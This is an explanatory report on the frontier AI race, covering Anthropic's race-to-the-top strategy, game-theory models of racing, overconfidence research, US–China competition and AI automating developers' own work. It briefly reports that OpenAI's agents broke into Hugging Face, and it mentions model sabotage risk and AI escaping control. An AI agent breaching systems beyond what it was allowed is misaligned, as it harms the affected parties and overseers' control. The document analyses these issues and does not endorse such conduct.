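But Amodei admits to "a real tension". A leading company has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says the method still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. How close to the front Anthropic needs to be therefore depends on how fast it would lose influence if it dropped back, and how much its rivals would slow down if it did. Amodei doesn't estimate either. He says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy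 overall.

Other developers adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, and both Anthropic and GovAI connect these frameworks with later laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all draw on the idea that a frontier developer should publish how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. A law can also apply to companies that aren't concerned about their reputation among job candidates.

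It is hard to know how much of this Anthropic caused. Governments were pressing for the same thing, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 they persuaded 16 companies to promise safety frameworks. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the threat of legislation helps a voluntary example work, because one responsible company makes the others look bad to regulators. He also said that companies differ in how closely they follow their own policies. His recruiting story would be stronger evidence if he named the practices and the dates on which rivals adopted them.

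Precautions that demand more of a company have spread less. Publishing a framework takes a small team a few months, and a filter against biological weapons inconveniences few paying customers. But keeping Anthropic's original promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready could have meant losing its place at the frontier, and the company has since dropped that promise. Anthropic also hoped that when its models reached a dangerous level, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act together. It reported in February 2026 that this had mostly not happened, partly because its tests gave ambiguous results. Competition for staff and reputation seems able to spread precautions that a company can take while continuing to race.

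If the race to the top works, it weakens the case for being first. The more thoroughly rivals adopt Anthropic's methods, the less it matters whether Anthropic or one of them builds AGI first.

### Hurrying for the sake of safety

Tan uses the term *benevolent preemption* for racing to stop a less careful rival from reaching AGI first. In the earlier example of Tan's model, deploying AGI costs 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe costs each player 100. Leading is better than following if AGI is worth more than 12.5.

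Now suppose that a player thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%. By deploying first, it expects to reduce the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, which is worth 5 to it. Tan calls this extra reason to go first the *saviour premium*:

saviour premium = catastrophe cost × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

The premium offsets half the cost of deployment, so AGI now has to be worth only 6.25 for the player to prefer leading. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 200, the premium would be 10. That would offset the whole cost, and the player would rather go first even if AGI were worth almost nothing. In Tan's basic model, a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from deploying, but in this version it gives players more reason to deploy first, especially those who fear a catastrophe most.

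If both players believe this about each other, both hurry, although at most one of them can be right. Suppose each player's AGI would really be 75% likely to be safe, and hurrying reduces this to 70%. Whoever wins, the world then faces a 30% risk of catastrophe, which is higher than the 25% each player feared from its rival.

The premium depends on a gap in safety, and a developer can close that gap without racing by giving its rival better safety methods. In Tan's example, sharing whatever accounts for the five-percentage-point gap would remove the premium. Developers who want only a safe outcome should therefore share their safety research, and Amodei lists publishing it among the ways to start a race to the top.

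Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as real examples, and says Anthropic's strategy effectively requires it to outpace less careful rivals. Amodei rejects that description, writing that the race to the top is not a hurry to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. He is probably sincere, but a company that has more influence when it leads has a reason to hurry either way. Musk's emails about DeepMind fit Tan's account better, because he feared what that rival would do with AGI and responded by demanding speed.

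### Staying ahead of China

Governments and companies make the same argument about countries. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later started an AI investment fund, argues that superintelligence would give whichever country had it a decisive military advantage. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to build it before China does. He also argues that a comfortable lead would make superintelligence safer, because the leader could use some of the extra time to work on alignment, while a lead of only a month or two would leave no time for caution.

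Amodei made a similar case to ChinaTalk. If the United States and China were level, he said, each would have good reason to keep pushing, because AI is worth so much economically and militarily. If the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its own AI safe. He prefers to create that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, which slows China without requiring the United States to speed up. He noted that one law can cover all Western companies, but nothing comparable binds the United States and China. He was sceptical of cooperation but thought it worth trying, and he told people who want a pause to find evidence of danger that would convince both governments. In his November 2026 essay he still insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he welcomes a new hotline through which the two countries can report AI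 incidents.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes the premise that China is racing for superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes him as writing that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the claim that many of the people who promote the story profit from it, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

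American technology companies began citing competition with China to head off regulation soon after the Chinese government published its national AI plan in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article gives Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony as an example. American officials now use the argument too. Lawfare quotes Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This history explains why the argument spread, but it doesn't show whether the argument is true, because a self-serving argument can still be correct.

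The evidence about China's aims is mixed. Its 2017 plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, a broader goal than building AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that the government's strategy puts long-term economic development first. Brookings describes rapid growth in robotaxis, delivery drones and humanoid robots, where China benefits from cheap, large-scale manufacturing. Some Chinese founders do want AGI, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, but they have far fewer chips than their American rivals. If the government decided to back them fully, its 2025 priorities would be a poor guide to what it did next.

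*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if Americans come to believe the two countries are in a race, even if China isn't racing now. It also notes that the US government has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which is odd behaviour for a country that believes it is in a race for survival. If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, one country's false belief that the other is racing is enough to start a race.

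Even if Amodei and Aschenbrenner are right about China, a national lead makes AI safer only if developers use it to work on safety. If one American company used six months of the lead for testing, its American competitors could catch up within weeks. These companies would all have to slow down together, which would probably take the kind of law that politicians oppose by pointing to China. The lead is also much shorter than two years, since the best Chinese models are only months behind.

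### When the rival disappears

In his 2015 email, Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows what can happen when people build a technology because they believe someone worse would build it anyway, and that belief turns out to be false.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos early in 1944. He explained in his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that he had feared German scientists would build a bomb for Hitler, and had thought only the threat of retaliation would prevent its use. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its attempt. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

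Nearly all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered in May 1945. When he asked other scientists why they had carried on, they most often said they were curious whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. Rotblat was recalling these conversations forty years later and had an interest in how his own choice compared, but the timing doesn't depend on his memory. Fear of a German bomb had brought many of the scientists to Los Alamos, and most of them kept working after that threat had gone.

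The Manhattan Project also had a rival besides Germany. Rotblat recalled hearing its military head, General Leslie Groves, say in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Similarly, OpenAI's founders feared that DeepMind would get too far ahead, but when ChatGPT made OpenAI the best-known AI company in 2022, it had other competitors to worry about and didn't slow down. A developer would do this if each new rival really were dangerous, but also if it wanted to win and found rivals a convenient reason to continue.

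Developers and governments could at least check whether the rival they fear is as close as they think. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any government-led AGI project devote significant intelligence resources to measuring China's real progress, because a false belief in an arms race could lead the project to take needless risks. Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI before. Musk took the opposite view in 2016, writing that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is sensible advice for a company that only wants to win, but overestimating a rival is also dangerous when a company is cutting safety tests to keep up.

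### Whether it matters who does it

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers people who defend harmful work by saying that somebody else would do it if they refused. He accepts that this can be a good defence if it is true and the person has counted all the effects, including the example they set to others.

Glover is much less sympathetic to people who say their own contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl and clearly leaves that person hungry. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is still responsible for a share of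 the harm. Developers that each add a small amount of risk to the world are in much the same position.

Bernard Williams's example, from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), is closer to a founder's choice. George is a chemist with a family to support and little chance of finding work. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone without such scruples who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A person who judges actions only by their results would tell George to take it. Williams objects that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, distinct from our responsibility for what we fail to prevent others from doing. He argues that people lose their integrity if they give up their deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that the efficient choice.

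A reader who thinks, unlike Williams, that George should take the job could still object to founding another AI company. The laboratory has only one job, so by accepting it George keeps the enthusiast out, and he can then work as slowly as he dares. Altman and Musk displaced nobody at DeepMind by starting OpenAI, and the new company had to work quickly to keep up. A cautious researcher who fills a vacancy at an existing developer is more like George, if the company would otherwise have hired someone less careful.

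## Overconfidence about risk and about one's own safety

A researcher who joins a frontier developer to make it safer, or a founder who starts a new one, relies on their own estimates of how dangerous the technology is, how well they could control it, and how they compare with whoever would otherwise do the work. *Overconfidence* means overrating one's ability, one's standing relative to others, or the accuracy of one's beliefs. It may lead a developer to race into a danger it would avoid if it judged the risk correctly.

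### Three ways to be overconfident

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separate three errors that other psychologists had often treated as one.

| Error | Example from a quiz | Example from an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overestimation: rating one's own ability too highly | A student thinks she got five answers right, but got three | A developer thinks its filters stop 99% of requests for help with a weapon, but they stop 80% |
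| Overplacement: ranking oneself too high against others | A student thinks she came top, but half the class beat her | Each of five developers thinks it is the most careful |
| Overprecision: being too sure | People give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, and it usually doesn't | A developer is certain that the risk from its next model is below 1%, when its tests can't rule out 10% |

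People can overrate their own ability without thinking they are better than others. Suppose everyone in a class expects to score 5 out of 10, but the quiz is hard and they all score 2. One student senses that it went badly, but not how badly, so she guesses that she scored 3. She knows even less about how the others did, so her guess for them is 4, closer to the original 5. She has overestimated her own score but still thinks she did worse than everyone else. After an easy quiz on which everyone scores 8, she might guess 7 for herself and 6 for the others, and wrongly believe that she beat the class.

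Moore and Healy found this pattern across many earlier experiments. In one, students estimated, on average, only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon.

Making a superintelligence safe is very hard, so their theory predicts that developers will overrate their own safety work but assume that their rivals are doing better. At least one developer seems to assume that its rivals are doing worse. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people there "believe no one else will act responsibly", according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). Perhaps developers compare themselves on easier tasks, such as publishing a safety framework. They also know their own good intentions but mostly hear about their rivals' accidents. In its simplest form, the theory also describes people with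 no prior reason to think themselves better than the rest, while several AI companies exist because their founders thought they were better.

Overprecision is easier to predict, because people are too sure of themselves on hard and easy tasks alike. Moore and Healy report that how researchers ask the question changes the size of the error, but doesn't make people too unsure. Anthropic may have made this error in 2023, when it told investors that nobody would be able to catch the leading developers of 2025 and 2026, though it was seeking money and so had a reason to sound surer than it was.

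### Entering a crowded market

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether overconfidence leads people to start too many businesses. Groups of 12 to 16 people played a game. In each round, everyone decided at the same time whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful firms. The successful entrants shared $50, with higher ranks getting more, and every other entrant lost $10. Those who stayed out gained and lost nothing.

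In a market with room for four, the top four entrants earned $20, $15, $10 and $5. If nine people entered, the other five lost $50 between them, cancelling the winners' gains. With ten entrants, the group lost money overall.

Chance decided the rankings in some rounds, and a test of skill, such as a trivia quiz, decided them in others. Participants took the test only after making all their decisions. More people entered when skill counted, and a general taste for gambling couldn't explain the difference, because the prizes were the same in both kinds of round. The effect was stronger in groups of volunteers who had signed up knowing that skill at trivia would help them win. They seem to have forgotten that the others in the room had signed up for the same reason, a mistake that Camerer and Lovallo call *reference group neglect*.

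The researchers also asked participants to predict how many people would enter. Many entered even when their own predictions implied that entrants would lose money on average. Camerer and Lovallo interpreted this as a sign that these participants expected to do better than the average entrant.

Real founders give similar answers. When Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 entrepreneurs for a 1988 paper, 81% rated their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39% thought a business like theirs had a chance of 70% or more.

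Like Camerer and Lovallo's volunteers, the founders of AI companies chose a contest in which they thought their skill would count, and they faced rivals who had done the same. But Don Moore and Daylian Cain found in 2007 that too many people enter contests on easy tasks and too few enter contests on hard ones. If building AGI seems hard to everyone, founders should tend to rank themselves too low against others, which would discourage them from trying.

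A founder with a small chance of success can also have good reason to enter, because the prize is so large. People who stayed out of the experimental market lost nothing, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm people who had never started a company. The number of AI companies is therefore weak evidence that their founders are overconfident.

### How misjudging the risk changes the two-developer game

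In the two-developer game, going slow is always better if the catastrophe cost D is 200. If both developers go slow, each then expects to gain 37.5.

Now suppose both developers underestimate every probability of disaster by half. They think the risk is 2.5% if both go slow, 12.5% if one goes fast and 20% if both do, when it is really 5%, 25% and 40%.

| Choices | What the developer thinks it will get | What it can really expect |
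| --- | --- | --- |
| Both go slow | 43.75 | 37.5 |
| It goes fast, its rival goes slow | 53.75 | 17.5 |
| It goes slow, its rival goes fast | −16.25 | −42.5 |
| Both go fast | 0 | −50 |

Going fast now seems better to each developer whatever the rival does, by 10 against a slow rival and by 16.25 against a fast one. Both developers race, thinking they will break even on average, but their actual expected loss is 50 each.

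A smaller error can also start a race. If the developers estimate the risks at less than two-thirds of their true values, each races whatever the other does. If they estimate them at 80%, they are in a trust dilemma.

One mistaken developer is enough to harm both. If one developer estimates the risks at half their true size and the other judges them correctly, the mistaken one goes fast and can expect 17.5, instead of the 37.5 it would have expected by going slow. The other suffers more from the mistake, because even its best choice, going slow, leaves it expecting to lose 42.5.

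Good evidence about the risks would stop this race without an agreement, because developers that knew the true probabilities would each choose to go slow. The same evidence wouldn't help in the original game, where D is 80 and the developers race even though their beliefs are accurate. An enforceable agreement would work in both cases. Even developers that think the risks are half their true size would prefer both going slow, which they expect to yield 43.75 each, to both racing, which they expect to yield 0. A developer's support for such an agreement therefore doesn't prove that it has judged the danger correctly.

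Overrating one's chance of winning can have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer thinks it has an 80% chance of beating an equally fast rival, instead of 50%, and a 95% chance of winning if it alone goes fast, instead of 90%. If it judges the risks of disaster correctly, it would expect to win 76 by going slow against a slow rival and 71.25 by going fast. It would have no reason to cut corners, even before counting the damage from a disaster. Overplacement may therefore draw people into a race, as in Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, but then make them less inclined to cut corners.

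Overprecision matters most when a developer could learn more before acting. Suppose one developer is certain its model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and another thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Both expect the same risk on average, so they would make the same choice if they had to decide today. But the unsure developer has a reason to spend six months finding out which figure is right, while the certain one sees no point in waiting.

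### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers can take too many risks even if they are neither selfish nor overconfident on average. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can take a step that would affect everyone. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

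Bostrom and colleagues show that if everyone in such a group wants what is best for all but acts on their own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, the *winner's curse*. If twenty people bid for a jar of coins and their guesses at its value are right on average, the winner probably guessed too high.

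Suppose five developers each have an AI model that would be dangerous to release, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 67%. With ten developers, it would be about 89%.

Developers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers use similar training methods and tests, hire one another's staff and read the same research. If their errors were perfectly correlated, all five would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release would be only 20%. But then a developer couldn't discover its mistake by asking the others, because they would have made the same one.

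| Rule for releasing a dangerous model | Chance of release if errors are independent | Chance if all five make the same errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any developer can act alone | 67% | 20% |
| At least three of the five must agree | 6% | 20% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 20% |

Deciding together protects developers very well against one developer's unusual mistake, but not against a mistake the whole industry makes. To catch a shared mistake, the group would need people who use different methods or start from different assumptions.

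Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group pool their evidence or defer to the majority. A developer could also act on this idea alone. If it is the only one of five that thinks a release is safe, it should treat the other four's reluctance as evidence that it is wrong. But it would need to know why they were holding back, since they might lack a model worth releasing.

*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that acting without everyone's consent usually does more good than harm. If each of the five developers had a 20% chance of wrongly judging a safe step dangerous, requiring unanimous consent would indeed block that step 67% of the time. Whether it is worse to block a safe step or to take a dangerous one depends on whether the mistake can be undone. A company can withdraw a disappointing product, but it may be unable to recall an AI that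 has escaped its control.

### Who joins and who leaves

A company's confidence also depends on who works there. Suppose half of a company's 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and half at 25%, for an average of 15%. If 20 of the more worried researchers leave and the company replaces them with people who say 5%, the average falls to 11%, although nobody has changed their mind. People who think nobody should build such AI probably never apply.

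The Brussels Times reports that Coxon, a specialist in pre-training (the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data), left OpenAI for Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach. Later the same year he left AI altogether. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. When worried researchers change companies, the company they leave probably becomes more confident and the one they join less so.

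Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to get there first. This is the impression of one person who had just resigned, but he had worked at both companies and his criticism was fairly specific. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake.

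If Coxon is right, people who worry about AI can stay at Anthropic as long as they trust the company more than its rivals. Evan Hubinger, who agreed with him about the danger but stayed, fits this description. The company would then lose people who doubt that it is better than its competitors and keep people who fear a catastrophe. This would encourage overplacement without making anyone underestimate the risk. Pay, friendships and unfinished work also keep people in their jobs, so staying doesn't prove that they have confidence in the company.

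An employer can also fire people. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no more specific reason.

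The researchers disputed this. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. He had been working with other developers to preserve people's ability to monitor AI, and the three wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluation group that OpenAI had brought in, but that talking to METR was his job.

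Both accounts concern how the researchers handled information, and the public can't judge between them without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. A safety researcher can break a reasonable rule protecting company secrets. But the effect on the remaining staff depends on what they believe happened. The three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. If worried employees keep quiet, managers hear as few warnings as they would if those employees had left. Anonymous staff surveys from before and after the dismissals would show whether employees had become less willing to speak up.

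### Are developers in fact overconfident?

Nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe, so researchers can't directly check whether developers underestimate it, but they can compare developers' estimates with other people's.

Some leaders of AI companies have given high estimates of the risk from AI. In September 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and earlier that year Elon Musk put the chance of annihilation at about 20%. Demis Hassabis has said only that the risk isn't zero.

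Employees such as Hubinger have been just as frank about the risk. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback while at OpenAI, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

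For comparison, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026, which asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The experts answered separately for a future in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which, by 2030, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. In a larger 2023 survey, which asked thousands of AI researchers about extinction or something similarly bad, the median answer was 5%, or 10% with one wording of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

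| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone within a decade | Above 10% |
| Nanda | Human extinction | At least 10% |
| Median expert in 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
| Median expert in 2026, if progress is slow | The same | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
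| Median researcher in 2023 | Extinction or similar | 5–10% |

Developers who name a figure therefore tend to see more danger than the typical outside expert. Hubinger's estimate is the clearest case, because it covers a worse outcome than the 2026 survey did and a fairly short period, yet is higher than the experts' figure for 2050. A weakness of this comparison is that people who worry a lot are more likely to announce a number. Nobody has published a representative survey of the staff at each frontier developer.

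The outside experts also took the risk seriously. Their median estimate was a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They disagreed about what would follow. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A person can therefore expect serious accidents and still think a global catastrophe unlikely.

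Other surveys show how much the answer depends on the question. When researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, extinction was not the main answer. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes their concerns as "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could still worry more about other things. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of AI researchers in a late-2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

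These figures are evidence against the simplest version of the overconfidence explanation, that developers race because they see less risk in AI than other people do. A company may lose little by announcing a high risk, since doing so also advertises how powerful its products are. But it would be strange for Hubinger to exaggerate the danger in a post that also admitted his employer had no plan for dealing with it.

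Overconfidence could still explain the race if developers admit the general risk but exempt themselves from it. Many drivers know how many people die on the roads but think they can safely text at the wheel. In the two-developer game with D at 200, suppose each developer knows how dangerous its rival is but thinks its own haste adds no risk. Each would then go fast whatever the other did. Once both were racing, each would warn of a 25% chance of disaster, but the real chance would be 40%.

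Outsiders could look for this error by asking each developer how much of the total risk comes from its own work. If five developers all put the total at 20% and their own share at 1%, their shares would add up to only 5%. Developers don't publish such figures. In 2025 Anthropic judged that the risk of sabotage by one of its models was very low, but that model already existed, and most of the danger that worries Anthropic's staff comes from more capable models.

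Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". This suggests that he had trusted the company's safeguards too much. By contrast, Jakub Pachocki said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough, which includes his own, and Hubinger wrote that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to solve it for superintelligence. Neither of these two seems to overestimate what his company can do. They could still be wrong to think that a rival would do worse, and to test that belief they would need to know as much about the rival's precautions as about their own.

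## Employees who automate their own work

*Self-displacement* is a developer's loss of its own work, income, standing or control to the AI it builds. This has already begun for employees, and most of them continue to automate their own work. Engineers can see AI taking over their jobs from month to month, whereas it is hard to check whether developers have misjudged the chance of a catastrophe.

### How much of the work AI does

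Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the company's share prospectus. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic had put the increase at eight times for the second quarter, and had warned that even this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality. Either output per engineer grew more than fivefold in three months, or the two figures measure somewhat different things.

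Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. The estimate includes work other than coding. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. For example, it might find and repair a fault in a data pipeline, test the repair, and ask an engineer whether to deploy it. Anthropic weights each task by how long people work on it and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes. Reuters reported that Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research and did none of it entirely by itself.

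OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, instead measures how often AI agents succeed at tasks that researchers hand to them.

| Task | Success without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over, so these figures may overstate how much the agents themselves have improved. The agents' success varies greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs a finished model.

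None of these measures shows how much faster AI itself is improving. The evaluation group METR spent about eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving at clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. A 45-fold rise in code therefore accompanied roughly a doubling in the pace of progress. METR had no comparison group, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

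### What people still do

People mostly choose the goals and judge the results. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

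The same division of labour appears in everyday programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People usually decided what to do, and Claude how to do it. People who knew more about the subject, such as accounting, succeeded more often. But training in how to write software gave little advantage, since people in every other major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers did.

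Researchers have usually considered coming up with ideas to be the part of their work safest from automation. OpenAI staff said the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from people, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff still complained about the agents' poor research judgment, but one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

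### What Anthropic's engineers told their employer

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) is the most detailed account of how these employees feel. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 records of staff using Claude Code in February and August 2025.

The engineers said they used Claude in 59% of their work, compared with 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Many said they kept planning and design for themselves, but those tasks had risen from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use in six months.

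Employees had different views about losing skills. One engineer admitted to losing them but said, "I just don't need them anymore!" Another worried less about personal skills than about supervision, because someone who stops writing code may lose the ability to notice when Claude's code is dangerous. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way" and said only an experienced person would have recognised it as a mistake.

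Many of these employees found it hard to say what their careers would look like in a few years. One was optimistic in the short term but expected AI to eventually "make me and many others irrelevant". Another described "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job".

Anthropic didn't report how many people shared these fears. It interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and people with strong opinions may have been keener to take part. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the study's questionnaire, first asks for the respondent's name. Employees who had to give their names had a reason to sound positive about their company's product, so the gloomy remarks are more believable than the cheerful ones.

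Later staff surveys focus on output. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. An anonymous survey of how long employees expected their jobs to last, and how much of their wealth was in company shares, would give better evidence of why they continue to automate their own work.

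### Why one engineer keeps going

An engineer who refuses to automate her job does very little to save it. If 500 equally productive engineers could automate their own jobs in 1,000 working days, or about four years, and one of them refused, the other 499 would need 1,002 days. Her refusal would give everyone two more days of work, but she might lose the whole four years if the company dismissed her. All 500 would keep their jobs for longer if they refused together, but a rival company could still build the AI and sell it to their employer.

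This reasoning is weaker for a few people with rare skills, whose refusal might cause months of delay. It is also weaker for employees who act as a group, as some tried to do with a public statement in July 2026.

Employees also compete with one another, in a small version of the race trap. When OpenAI surveyed 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This doesn't mean that OpenAI planned any dismissals, but it suggests what might happen in a team of ten if a manager thought the same way. If nobody used agents, all ten would stay. If one person used them, that person would be the last to go. If everyone used them, the manager could keep six people, and each would have a 60% chance of staying. Using agents is each person's best choice, although all ten would be safer if none of them did.

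Employees who own shares in their company can profit from automation even if it takes their jobs. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and could earn $150,000 elsewhere once AI replaces her. She keeps her job for five years if AI progresses slowly, but only two if it progresses fast. Fast progress therefore costs her $250,000 a year for three years, or $750,000. If it also makes her shares worth 50% more than they would be with slow progress, she gains overall only if the shares would be worth more than $1.5 million with slow progress, ignoring tax and interest.

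| Employee | Shares if progress is slow | Change in shares if it is fast | Lost pay | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early employee | $20 million | +$10 million | −$0.75 million | +$9.25 million |
| Mid-career employee who owns all her shares outright | $2 million | +$1 million | −$0.75 million | +$0.25 million |
| The same, but she forfeits half her shares when her job ends | $2 million | −$0.5 million | −$0.75 million | −$1.25 million |
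| Recent recruit | $0.3 million | +$0.15 million | −$0.75 million | −$0.6 million |
| Contractor without shares | None | None | −$0.75 million | −$0.75 million |

The employee in the third row loses because companies usually spread share awards over several years of service, and automation could end her job before she has received all her shares.

The gain also depends on the company doing well. If fast progress carried a one in five chance of making the shares worthless, they would be worth only 20% more on average. An employee would then need $3.75 million in shares to break even, and the mid-career employee in the second row would lose $350,000 on average. She could protect herself by selling her shares, but then she would gain nothing from faster progress.

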